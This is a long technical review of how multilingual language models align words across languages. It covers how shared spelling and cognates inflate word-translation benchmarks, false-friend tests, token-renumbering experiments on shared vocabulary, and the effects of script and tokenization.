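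Shared spelling adds to this problem. By Bafna and colleagues' definition, a layer that merely repeats the Spanish "cultura" would count as correct, because the Portuguese and Italian words are identical. The figures for Hindi are lower, and shared spelling affects them less because few of the other languages use Hindi's script. They are still above half, so the barrier is probably real even if the measure exaggerates it.

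The first stage also depends somewhat on the target language. With Spanish input, the share of words for which an earlier layer of Aya-23 was correct was 32.9 percentage points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic. The target should make no difference if the model found the concept in exactly the same way each time. In a check on four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B was about as accurate in earlier layers as the 8B model. Its final answers were better, but a large share of its errors still came from the second stage.

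### Harder words, other tasks and newer models

Most of these experiments use easy words. Dumas and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, such as a book or a lemon. Nearly every language has words for these things, so a representation shared across languages should be easiest to find with them. Dumas and colleagues did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no simple equivalent in most languages.

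Körner and colleagues used a broader list of 398 nouns, including "poverty" and "culture". After patching, the model usually produced the right word for common nouns, but it failed more often on rarer ones and almost never produced some of them. For the rarest French and Spanish words, patching in the averaged hidden state worked less well than ordinary translation into English. When patching failed, the model more often gave a related word, such as "dress" for "skirt", than an unrelated one. The common code may be vaguer for rare words, or the model may be worse at turning it into the exact word. The list contained only nouns, so words such as "the" or "of" may behave differently.

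The order in Llama 2 may also depend on the prompt. The prompt's five examples show the output language before the word to be translated appears, which could be why the model determines the language first. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, the stage with the old concept in the new language was less distinct, so the computations of language and concept seem to overlap more. Dumas and colleagues also mention that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recall facts.

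Work on newer models has begun to move from single words to whole sentences. *Translation Heads* (2026) applies activation patching to sentence translation in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, with separate prompts that disrupt either the output language or the translation itself. For Gemma 3 12B, it covers translation between English and ten languages, including Swahili and Wolof. These models are still fairly small, and the largest model in any of the experiments above has 70 billion parameters. Patching requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not give outsiders for their strongest models.

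## Shared spelling in the test words

Some attention heads copy text token by token, so a language model can match German "Terminal" with French "terminal" without using the meaning. The effect on a word translation score depends on how many test pairs look alike, and in the standard lexicons a large share do.

### What the identical pairs are

Laville and colleagues found that, on average, 31.3% of the word pairs in each MUSE lexicon linking German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese had identical spelling. The share was 49.2% from German to French but only 29.2% from French to Italian, although French is much more closely related to Italian than to German. So most of the identical pairs can't come from shared vocabulary.

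Laville and colleagues sorted 767 of the German-French pairs and 465 of the French-Spanish ones by hand:

| Kind of identical pair | German-French | French-Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| First names, such as "Bryan" | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Other names, such as "Nebraska" | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Doubtful pairs, such as "freedom" | 48.9% | 40.9% |
| Real cognates, such as "terminal" | 5.2% | 6.0% |

The doubtful pairs include acronyms, the colour code "#ffffff" and many words that are English rather than German or French. Only about one pair in twenty was a real cognate. Even in the English-Russian lexicon, 2.4% of pairs were identical, such as "motors" and "teen", with the Russian side also written in Latin letters.

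Many other pairs are similar without being identical. A common measure of similarity is Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other. "Culture" and "cultura" have a distance of 1. After Laville and colleagues removed the identical pairs, 40.1% of the rest had a distance of 3 or less. The figure was 69.8% for Portuguese-Spanish and 44.4% for French-English.

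### Scores for similar and different spellings

They then scored the similar pairs (distance 3 or less) separately from the rest. These are the results for VecMap in mean average precision (MAP). The second group of lexicons is the one by Czarnowska and colleagues, with all the inflected forms of each word:

| Lexicon | Different spelling | Similar spelling |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Spanish-French | 78.9% | 91.2% |
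| MUSE, French-Italian | 71.3% | 88.7% |
| MUSE, Italian-Spanish | 63.3% | 87.6% |
| MUSE, English-French | 46.8% | 68.3% |
| MUSE, English-Russian | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| **MUSE, average** | **62.3%** | **74.4%** |
| Inflected forms, Spanish-French | 16.2% | 62.9% |
| Inflected forms, French-Italian | 19.7% | 71.4% |
| Inflected forms, Italian-Spanish | 11.5% | 58.9% |
| **Inflected forms, average** | **15.8%** | **64.4%** |

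English-Russian is the only lexicon where the similar pairs scored lower, because edit distance doesn't work between scripts. Russian "культура" and English "culture" have no characters in common, so their distance is the length of the longer word, 8. "Да" and "yes" have a distance of 3. The measure therefore puts the cognates in the group with different spelling and the unrelated short words in the group with similar spelling. Without English-Russian, the MUSE averages are 65.1% and 84.0%, so the printed averages understate the gap.

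One remedy is to write both words in the same alphabet before comparing them. "Kultura" is only two edits away from "culture". Another is to compare sounds, as *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) does for Arabic and Hebrew. Even within one script, edit counts can mislead for short words. English "sea" and French "mer" are two edits apart and would count as similar. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer word helps, since it gives 2/3 for this pair and 1/7 for "culture" and "cultura".

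It is less clear why VecMap does so much better on similar pairs, because it never compares letters directly. Similar spelling may still influence its results through the word vectors, which came from fastText, a program that builds a word's vector partly from the vectors of short letter sequences inside it.

Word frequency may also explain why VecMap favors translations spelled like the English word. For English "arch", VecMap ranked "arche" first and "voûte" third. "Arche" looks more like "arch", but it also occurs 7,407 times in the French text, compared with 541 for "voûte". Among the English words with at least two French translations, VecMap's top-ranked translation was the closest in spelling for 74%, and both the closest and the most frequent for 51%. These figures don't separate the effect of spelling from that of frequency.

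The doubtful translations in those lexicons probably also contribute to the gap of nearly 49 points on the inflected forms. They seldom resemble the source word, so most of them end up in the group with different spelling and lower its score.

Word pairs spelled the same in both languages are not always easy for a program that works with word vectors. When Laville and colleagues removed these pairs from the five MUSE lexicons, VecMap's average MAP fell only from 76.7% to 74.3%. For Spanish-French it rose slightly, from 87.9% to 88.5%, perhaps because many of the identical pairs were names, whose vectors depend on the training text. For English-French it fell from 72.8% to 63.8%.

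Removal had a larger effect on a program that trains one set of vectors on the combined text of both languages. Its average fell from 62.8% to 57.6%. In this program, a word spelled the same in both languages starts with a single vector, whatever it means in each.

### What a single score can hide

Suppose two models take a test in which 49.2% of the pairs are identical, as in the German-French lexicon, and each word has one listed translation. The scores of the models are invented:

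| | Identical pairs | Other pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 67.1% |
| Model B | 70% | 64% | 67.0% |
| Program that copies its input | 100% | 0% | 49.2% |

Model A's total is 0.492 × 95 + 0.508 × 40 = 67.1. By their totals, the two models look equally good, but B is right far more often when spelling can't help. B is weaker on pairs that are mostly names and English fragments, which hardly matter for shared meaning.

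The copying program contains no German or French vocabulary, yet it gets almost half the words right. A model that scores 55% on this test beats it by only six points, though the score might suggest that the model connects more than half of its vocabulary across the two languages. Laville and colleagues mention earlier work in which a simple method based on identical words easily outperformed mappings.

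When words have several listed translations, copying the English word is correct more often than the share of identical pairs suggests. The English-French lexicon has 1.96 translations per English word, and 21.0% of its pairs are identical. An English word can have only one identical translation, so copying gives a correct answer for about 0.21 × 1.96 = 41% of the words.

### Controls for spelling

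The simplest control is to report the copying program's score next to the model's. This takes a few lines of code and shows how much of the test can be solved without knowing either language. But it doesn't show whether a given model copies, and it doesn't account for pairs with similar but not identical spelling, like "culture" and "cultura".

Laville and colleagues recommend removing the identical pairs. This loses little of value, because only about 40 of the 767 German-French pairs they sorted were real cognates. But it also shortens the test, which makes the score less precise.

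They also recommend scoring word pairs with similar and different spellings separately, which would expose the difference between models A and B even if the test had no identical pairs. A tester also needs to match the two groups for word frequency, because otherwise the gap between the scores may show only that a model knows common words better. For every pair with similar spelling, the tester would pick a pair with different spelling whose words are about equally common.

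Researchers who study bilingual readers already do this kind of matching. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues, 2026) uses test sentences from an experiment in which Dutch speakers read either "The residents dislike the winter" or "The residents dislike the prison". "Winter" is also a Dutch word and "prison" is not, but the experimenters matched the target words for length and English frequency. They also kept the start of the sentence the same, so it could not favour either word.

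A tester could go further and remove all cognates. In the Portuguese-Spanish lexicon, 47.5% of the pairs are identical and 69.8% of the others are within three edits. Removing both groups would leave about 16% of the lexicon, or roughly 240 of 1,500 pairs. Those 240 would be unrepresentative, because the two languages share much of their everyday vocabulary. The score would also not be comparable to an English-Russian one, because the filter would remove very different parts of the vocabulary for each language pair.

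Cognates have the same meaning in both languages, and a model may represent that meaning in a common code while also using the spelling. A test without cognates would miss any sharing that exists mainly among them. Reporting cognates separately from other words keeps this information. However, a correct answer on a cognate can't show whether the model relied on the letters or the meaning, because both lead to the same answer.

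### Word pairs where spelling misleads

False friends distinguish a model that relies on spelling from one that relies on meaning. German "Gift" means "poison", but a model that relies on spelling will match it with English "gift".

Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty tested this in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025), with 420 word pairs each for English-Spanish, English-French and English-German. The pairs were cognates, false friends or translations with unrelated spellings. Linguists checked them against dictionaries and excluded words that share only some of their meanings, such as "police", which in French can also mean a typeface or an insurance policy. After seeing four examples of each label, the models labelled each pair "True" if the words had the same meaning and "False" if not. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

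| Model | Cognates | Translations with unrelated spelling | False friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6% | 72.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.2% | 71.6% | 29.1% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.0% |

BLOOMZ appears to be the exception because it answered "False" to almost everything, which is the correct answer for false friends. Llama 2 7B got 55.1% of the false friends right, somewhat better than the others, and about 83% of the cognates.

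The pattern is clearest for words spelled identically. All the models except BLOOMZ got 100% of the identical cognates right in all three language pairs, but only 0% to 8.8% of the identical false friends. A program that answered "True" whenever two words were identical would produce almost the same scores. On false friends with slightly different spellings, such as "blank" and Spanish "blanco" (which can mean a target), Llama 3 scored between 27.0% and 40.2%.

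The false friends were more similar in spelling than the cognates, because Tanwar and colleagues chose false friends that looked as alike as possible. In Llama 3, the average token overlap was 0.41 for the English-Spanish false friends and 0.23 for the cognates, where 1 means that the two words have exactly the same tokens. The overall scores therefore compare sets of words that differ in spelling similarity, so the separate results for identical words are better evidence.

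Missing vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain the models' failures. In another task in the same study, the models had to choose the right definition of a word from two, and for false friends the wrong definition was the meaning in the other language. For "embarazada", the options were being pregnant and being embarrassed. Llama 3.1 chose correctly for 71.8% of the Spanish words that have an identical false friend in English. If it chose at random for the words it hadn't learned, it had learned about 44% of them. Yet when it had to compare such words with their English counterparts, it labelled every pair as having the same meaning. So it had learned some of the meanings but didn't use them in the comparison, at least with this prompt.

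This is a problem for tests that rely on single word pairs without context, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of the Spanish meaning. When a prompt contains two identical words, only the instruction at the top indicates which one is Spanish. The model may just be failing to distinguish them.

### False friends in sentences

Sentences provide that missing clue. *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced StingrayBench, a test with 259 items for cognates and 446 for false friends. It covers English-German, Chinese-Japanese, Indonesian-Malay and Indonesian-Tagalog. The title comes from "selamat pagi", which means "good morning" in Indonesian and "thank you, stingray" in Tagalog.

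To make each item, a native speaker of one language wrote a sentence with the false friend, such as the Indonesian for "This morning, I feel so happy". A speaker of the other language translated it and then replaced the correct word with the false friend, so the Tagalog version means roughly "Today's stingray, I feel happy". In one task, a model decides which of the two sentences makes more sense, or whether both do. In the other, it gets one sentence and judges whether the sentence uses the word correctly.

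Cahyawijaya and colleagues combined a model's accuracy in the two languages, a and b, into one score:

score = √((a² + b²) / 2)

Several models reached 90% or more on cognates, including GPT-4o mini and the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya-23. Most models scored close to random guessing on false friends. English-German was usually the easiest pair. Indonesian-Malay was harder than Indonesian-Tagalog, even though models are usually trained on more Malay text than Tagalog, and larger models did no better than smaller ones on Indonesian-Malay. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect that Indonesian and Malay are so similar that models have trouble distinguishing them.

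The difference in scores between cognates and false friends may have a cause other than spelling. For cognates, the right answer is always that both sentences make sense, or that the usage is correct. A model that tends to accept any sentence will therefore score high on cognates and low on false friends, even if it ignores spelling. Adding sentences with a wrong word that isn't a false friend would help separate the two explanations. If a model accepts "today's stingray" but rejects "today's table", the shared spelling is probably the cause.

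In *False Friends or Cognates?*, Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia (2026) compiled six datasets of cognates and false friends for Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. In this newer study, too, models tended to do worse on the more closely related language pairs. Small models struggled, but large ones have clearly improved in recent years. Models usually find it easier to work across closely related languages, and ordinary word translation scores tend to be highest for them. These results are a reason to be cautious about those scores, because some of the advantage may come from words that a model matches without telling the two languages apart.

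### Results for stronger models

Liang and colleagues tested more recent models on Arabic and Hebrew, which have different scripts. Their test has 858 pairs of cognates (words with a common origin), 364 pairs of false friends, such as Arabic "laḥm" (meat) and Hebrew "leḥem" (bread), and 636 pairs of loanwords, such as the words for "sushi". They count the loanwords separately.

In one task, a model gets only the two words and has to classify them as one of the three kinds. In the other, it gets an Arabic and a Hebrew sentence and has to determine whether one or both use the word correctly. Both tasks have three options, so random guessing is correct about 33% of the time.

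| Model | Cognates, words alone | False friends, words alone | Cognates, sentences | False friends, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 47.0% | 88.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3% | 47.8% | 91.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.0% | 38.7% | 90.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 71.4% | 94.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 91.6% | 1.1% | 17.0% | 50.1% |

The first three models do better than chance on false friends but much worse than on cognates. Since Arabic and Hebrew have no letters in common, the models can't be matching characters directly. They must have learned which letters or sounds correspond, and they seem to treat words that match this way as likely to share a meaning.

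The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-pro are harder to interpret. GPT-4o was best on false friends when it saw only the words, but worst when it saw sentences. DeepSeek-v4-pro called almost nothing a false friend. A model that knew the meanings and used them should do well on both tasks, so these scores probably reflect a preference for certain answers more than knowledge of the words. The sentence task also has the same weakness as StingrayBench, which is that "both" is always the right answer for cognates. Most of Gemma 4's wrong answers on false friends in this task were "both".

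A simple comparison of word vectors did better on false friends than the language models. With loanwords left out, fastText vectors identified 61.5% of the false friends and 61.8% of the cognates, while Gemma 4 identified 43.1% and 88.9%. A method of this kind needs a cutoff for how close two vectors must be to count as the same meaning, and moving the cutoff raises one score while lowering the other. When both kinds of pairs count equally, Gemma 4 averaged 66.0% and fastText 61.7%. A program that compared only the words' sounds averaged 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

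Context helped the better models considerably. When Liang and colleagues asked models to name the kind of word pair, adding a sentence for each word raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy from 81.9% to 92.0%. Even if all its remaining errors were on false friends, its accuracy on those rose from 47.0% to at least 59%. This suggests that GPT-5.4 can work out the meanings and compare them, but relies on the form of the words when it has little other information. Several stronger models have appeared since, and they may well do better.

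The labels are also uncertain. Two linguists with native proficiency in both languages agreed on only 85% of a sample of 149 pairs, and nearly all their disagreements were about whether a pair was a cognate or a false friend. For example, the test counts Arabic "kharīf" (autumn) and Hebrew "ḥoref" (winter) as false friends, though both are seasons. A sample of this size would contain about 45 candidate false friends. If all 22 disagreements involved those candidates, almost half of the false-friend labels would be in doubt, but the true share is probably lower.

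### How bilingual people handle the same words

Bilingual people are also sensitive to shared spelling and sound, but in the experiments this mostly affects their speed. *Cross-lingual word embeddings and the structure of the human bilingual lexicon* (Merlo and Rodriguez, 2019) describes an experiment in which Dutch speakers heard the English word "desk" and had to find the matching picture. They were slower when another picture showed a lid ("deksel" in Dutch), but they didn't make more mistakes. Cognates speed people up, even speakers of Japanese and English, who can't be relying on shared letters.

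Reading experiments had similar results. The Dutch speakers read English words like "winter" faster than the matched control words. False friends slowed readers down in some studies and made no difference in others. One experiment that found no difference used 32 Dutch sentences containing words such as "brand" ("fire" in Dutch). Škrjanec and colleagues use the same sentences.

The language models' wrong answers therefore look worse than anything in these experiments, but the comparison is loose. The people were advanced learners who knew the words, and most of the experiments measured timing differences of fractions of a second. A model with little Tagalog in its training text may be more like a beginner, who could easily assume that a false friend means the same thing in both languages.

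Word vectors allow a slightly closer comparison with people, because distance can be used in place of reaction time. Merlo and Rodriguez compared English words with their Italian translations, their false friends and unrelated words. For example, "attend" should be at least as close to "frequentare", a correct translation, as to "attendere", which means to wait, and closer to "attendere" than to an unrelated word. They report that the vectors of two mapping programs showed the same effects as bilingual speakers. For language models, Škrjanec and colleagues could use the same sentences that people had read, and they trained small models with different vocabularies to find out when shared spelling affects models and people in the same way.

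## Training models with and without shared vocabulary

A model's representations of two languages may look more alike when the languages share tokens, for two possible reasons. The first is that shared tokens inflate the measure of alignment. "Actor" is the same token in English and Spanish, so both uses start from the same embedding, whatever the model has learned about Spanish. The second is that shared tokens help to cause alignment. "Actor" occurs near "film" in English and near "película" in Spanish, so training may move "film" and "película" closer together, and then other words around them.

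Comparing existing language pairs can't separate the effect of shared words from that of shared grammar, because languages that share many words usually share a lot of grammar as well. In an experiment in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), a BERT model trained only on English learned to find names in English text and then had to find them in other languages. Its success depended directly on how many word pieces the names shared with English, and it was close to zero for languages in other scripts. The model had no multilingual representation, so shared word pieces alone can produce what looks like transfer between languages. A better test is to train the same kind of model with and without shared word pieces.

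### Renumbering the tokens

A model receives token numbers, not letters, and each number has its own embedding, which starts out random. Researchers can therefore remove the overlap by renumbering the tokens of one language. If the tokenizer has N tokens, token x becomes:

x′ = x + N, if the text is in the second language and x is not in the set of tokens to be shared

x′ = x, otherwise

Suppose N is 1,000 and "pie" is token 57. It stays 57 in English text but becomes 1,057 in Spanish text, where it means "foot", unless the researchers choose to share it. The text, how the tokenizer splits it and the frequency of each token within a language stay the same. The model loses only the information that the two words are spelled alike.

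An older method shifts characters to an unused part of Unicode before tokenization. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, preferred to renumber the tokens instead, because BERT's tokenizer has special rules for punctuation and may split a word like "dry-cleaning" differently once its hyphen has been shifted.

As a side effect, renumbering increases the number of embeddings the model needs, so each gets less training. In the largest experiment of this kind, renumbering increased the English-Spanish model's size from 167.9 million to 235.9 million parameters.

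### Four degrees of sharing

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, ran that experiment. They trained 24 models that write text, each on English and one other language: Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. For every language pair there were four models, which shared:

- all the tokens that occur in both languages
- only tokens with similar meanings in the two languages
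- only tokens with different meanings
- no tokens

They sorted the tokens by meaning using an existing multilingual encoder, XLM-R. For each token, they averaged the hidden states from 100 occurrences in each language, then compared the two averages by cosine similarity. They called the top half of the ranking "high-similarity" tokens and the bottom half "low-similarity" tokens. The low-similarity group therefore includes fragments with no clear meaning as well as false friends.

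The groups contain equal numbers of tokens, but low-similarity tokens make up 66.8% of the running Spanish text and high-similarity tokens only 19.2%. With everything shared, shared tokens make up 99.0% of the text, because a token counts as shared if it occurs even once in both languages, and a large English collection contains plenty of stray Spanish.

### Which tokens looked alike

Kallini and colleagues then took the 500 highest-ranked and 500 lowest-ranked tokens and measured how similar their English and Spanish (or German, and so on) hidden states were in layer 6 of the new models. They report the difference between the two groups as an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A positive value means that tokens with the same meaning were more alike:

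| English and | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Different meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.13 | 4.16 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| German | 2.46 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Turkish | 1.77 | 3.51 | −1.15 | 0.56 |
| Chinese | 1.36 | 2.64 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| Arabic | 1.26 | 1.92 | −0.99 | 0.65 |
| Swahili | 1.71 | 2.57 | −1.64 | 0.66 |

The artefact explains the negative values. In all four of the more distant language pairs, when only tokens with different meanings were shared, those tokens looked more alike than tokens with the same meaning. Spanish and German showed no significant difference. A researcher who measured similarity on such tokens could conclude that a model had aligned two languages when it had only used the same embedding for both.

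The outer columns give a fairer comparison than the two middle ones, where by design one group of tokens has shared embeddings and the other doesn't. With no tokens shared, English "actor" and Spanish "actor" are separate tokens, just like "dog" and "perro". Tokens with the same meaning were still more alike than tokens with different meanings, by 0.5 to 1.0, so some alignment by meaning arose without help from spelling. With all tokens shared, both groups benefit equally from having one embedding, and the difference was larger, at 1.3 to 2.5. This suggests that sharing did more than raise every similarity by the same amount.

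However, all these tokens are written identically in the two languages. Kallini and colleagues did not measure whether "dog" moved closer to "perro" or rank candidate translations, so an effect size of 1.0 can't be converted into a word translation score. The low-similarity tokens are also much more frequent, which may affect the similarities for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Whether sharing helped transfer

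The stronger evidence that overlap is a cause comes from transfer. Kallini and colleagues trained each model further on an English task and tested it in the other language. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. These are the accuracies in the second language:

| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Different meanings shared | None shared |
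|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.59% | 73.99% | 74.55% | 42.67% |
| German | 69.44% | 69.98% | 69.30% | 35.01% |
| Turkish | 49.46% | 56.11% | 52.32% | 37.82% |
| Chinese | 63.29% | 60.42% | 55.87% | 36.35% |
| Arabic | 61.32% | 61.14% | 49.40% | 32.93% |
| Swahili | 48.24% | 49.26% | 43.49% | 33.75% |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost disappeared, even though the models had learned the task. Their English accuracy was between 74% and 80% in every setting. Transfer also almost disappeared in question answering. On XQuAD, the English-Spanish model got 36.5% of the Spanish answers exactly right with all tokens shared and 0.6% with none shared.

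The results in the second column are hard to explain if the model did this by recognising shared words in the test sentences, as the English-only BERT did with names. When only high-similarity tokens were shared, they made up 17.7% of the Spanish test sentences. The other 82% had token numbers that never appeared in English text, but the model's Spanish accuracy was less than five points below its English accuracy. The shared tokens must have helped to align much of the rest.

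Shared meaning mattered most when the languages were most different. The two groups of tokens are about equally common in Arabic text, at 9.9% and 8.2%, so Arabic gives the fairest comparison between them. Sharing the first group gave 61.1%, and sharing the second gave 49.4%. Many of the useful tokens are English words that appear in Arabic and Chinese sentences. Sharing even the second group worked better than sharing no tokens, which is the point of the paper's title.

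Sharing more tokens did not always improve scores. The English-Turkish model scored nearly seven points higher when it shared only the high-similarity tokens than when it shared all of them. Each setting had only one model, so chance in training may explain some of the smaller differences. But the drop in scores when no tokens are shared is far too large and consistent to be due to chance.

### Why encoders gave a different answer

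Two earlier studies had found almost no effect. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, trained BERT encoders on two languages and replaced English with "Fake-English", made by the Unicode shift. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, removed overlap by adding a language label to every word in the vocabulary. Both tested transfer from English on XNLI, so the results can stand next to those of Kallini and colleagues:

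| Study | Model | Language | Shared tokens | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and colleagues | Encoder | Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Kallini and colleagues | Writes text | Spanish | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Encoder | Chinese | 68.9% | 67.7% |
| Kallini and colleagues | Writes text | Chinese | 63.3% | 36.4% |

Without shared vocabulary, K and colleagues' encoders lost only 0.5 points for Hindi and 0.7 for Russian. At finding names, the encoders without overlap did slightly better for Spanish and Hindi and about three points worse for Russian. Word order mattered far more. When K and colleagues scrambled the words of the training sentences, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi.

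Wu and colleagues found that the languages needed to share layers. Giving each language its own first six layers, out of eight, lowered scores by 22.6 points on average. They also added overlap by replacing some training words with dictionary translations. This raised the Chinese score from 68.9% to 72.1% but left the French score at 74.0%. Extra shared words therefore helped their encoders with a distant language, even though removing the naturally shared words did little harm.

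The language pair and the task are the same, so they can't explain the disagreement. The number of layers can't either, since K and colleagues and Kallini and colleagues both used 12. The difference in training text makes the disagreement harder to explain. Kallini and colleagues used a collection of translated sentences, shuffled so that a sentence and its translation were rarely together, while the encoders learned from Wikipedia. Text with the same content in both languages should make alignment easier. Dufter and Schütze tested this on tiny encoders trained on the Bible. Their second "language" was English with every token renumbered. Nearest-neighbour word translation from the embeddings was correct for 88% of tokens when both languages had the same verses, but only 28% when each had a different half of the text.

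A more promising explanation is that encoders connect languages in other ways. BERT's training hides some words for the model to guess and replaces a few with random ones, which can come from the other language. The two languages also share the vectors that mark positions in a sentence and special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word. When Dufter and Schütze removed all three connections, word translation accuracy fell from 88% to 18%. Giving each language its own position vectors lowered accuracy more than either of the other two changes alone.

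But Wu and colleagues had also trained encoders with separate embeddings, position vectors and output layers for each language, and no random words from the other language. Transfer fell by only 4.5 points on average, and Chinese still reached 60.8%. At that scale, these links between the languages evidently help transfer but aren't essential to it.

The remaining difference is the training task. An encoder predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, while a model that writes text predicts the next token from those before it. Other experiments with next-token models also find that they depend on shared tokens. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same size as Kallini and colleagues' on English and a copy of English that differed only in its token numbers. When trained on equal amounts of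 each, the model failed to connect the two well. A token's embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with that of its copy, barely more than random pairs had, and the model predicted text worse than one trained on half as much ordinary English.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found the same with grammar. Their models first saw sentences showing that a verb agrees with its subject, not with the nearest noun, and then trained on English text without such evidence. When both rounds were in English with the same token numbers, what the models had learned partly carried over, but it did not when the second round used different token numbers. In *mOthello* (2024), which uses artificial languages for the moves of a board game, four shared tokens were enough for nearly perfect alignment.

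The training task is only the most likely explanation, because none of these studies tested it directly by training an encoder and a text-writing model on the same renumbered text. Training length might also explain the difference. K and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, while Kallini and colleagues trained for 100,000 larger ones, and Dufter and Schütze saw alignment appear late in training. But the similarities in Kallini and colleagues' models without overlap hardly changed between 20,000 and 100,000 steps.

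### How far the result reaches

Kallini and colleagues' models have 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings, far fewer than current language models have. Larger models may depend less on shared tokens. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained models with 1 billion parameters. Even the English-Arabic and English-Chinese models matched translated sentences well in their later layers. Arabic and Chinese share few words with English, though web text in both languages does contain some English.

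Real training text also rarely contains equal amounts of two languages. Schäfer and colleagues found that when one copy of English dominated the training text, the similarity between matching embeddings rose from 0.02 to 0.28. They found no similar gain in alignment for English and French, so it is unclear whether the imbalance in real training text makes up for a lack of shared vocabulary.

Two languages can also have a similar layout without overlap (claim (a)). Wu and colleagues fitted a rotation between separate BERT models for different languages and could translate MUSE words about as well as with ordinary word vectors. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) did the same for sentences with newer models that generate text. The two languages in Kallini and colleagues' models without overlap may therefore have had similar layouts in different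 places. Fitting a mapping would have shown whether they did. If so, shared tokens mainly bring the languages closer together (claim (b)), and a word translation test with a mapping would miss most of their effect.

### Cognates and false friends in Dutch and English

A token shared by two languages also appears more often in training. Škrjanec and colleagues examined this with small models trained on 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. They sorted identically written words by hand into 2,806 cognates and 511 false friends, then trained four models in which the languages shared tokens for both groups, only the cognates, only the false friends, or neither. The languages shared tokens for names and punctuation in all four models.

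They measured how surprising each model found a word in the sentences from the reading experiments:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Cognates and false friends were both less surprising than their control words whenever they had a shared embedding. The advantage was about one bit for cognates, which means they were about twice as probable as their controls, and about 2.6 bits for false friends, which means they were about six times as probable. Without sharing, neither group had a significant advantage. Human readers were faster on cognates but not on false friends. Only the model that shared just the cognates matched this pattern, and its training setup specified which words were cognates.

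The advantage seems to come mostly from frequency. A model with a shared vocabulary is trained on "brand" in both Dutch sentences about fires and English sentences about companies, which makes the token easier to predict. When Škrjanec and colleagues accounted for each word's frequency in both languages, the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant for either group. For false friends, it fell by about half and narrowly missed significance. The analysis can't fully separate frequency from other effects of sharing, because the control words hardly ever occur in the other language. It is also limited to 22 English and 32 Dutch sentence pairs and one training run per model.

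A model may do well on cognates without sharing meaning across languages, because it has seen their tokens in both. A tester who matches cognates with other words for frequency should add up how often each token appears in the training data for both languages, since a cognate that is rare in English may be common in Dutch.

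## Different scripts and uneven tokenization

A difference in script can lower a word translation score even when the model represents the two words alike, just as shared spelling can raise the score without shared meaning. Different scripts remove most of the tokens two languages could share, and they often come with more tokens per word and less training text.

### One word in three scripts

Llama 2 has one token for "flower" and one for its Chinese translation, "花". The Hindi word, "फूल" (phool), consists of three characters in the Devanagari script. Llama 2's tokenizer represents Devanagari characters as single tokens, according to *The Latin Substrate*, so the word takes three:

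| Word | Characters | Bytes | Tokens in Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| फूल | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 花 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, split Devanagari into pieces made of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. With one token per byte, "फूल" would take nine tokens, but real tokenizers join common sequences and usually use fewer.

Words split into many tokens are a problem for every version of the test. Each extra token is another chance to misspell the word, so a model that gets each token right with probability 0.9 would complete a nine-token word only 39% of the time. Scoring only the first token doesn't solve this, because almost all Hindi words begin with the same two bytes. A high probability for the first byte of "फूल" shows at most that the model is about to write in Devanagari or a related script.

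A nearest-neighbour test that uses the last token has a similar problem. The last byte of "फूल" is only one of the three bytes that encode the letter "l", so the test depends on the model having combined information from the whole word at that position. Kaplan and colleagues' patching results suggest that this doesn't always happen, even for English words. A tester could keep only single-token words, but that can leave very few, as it did for Korean in Gonen and colleagues' test.

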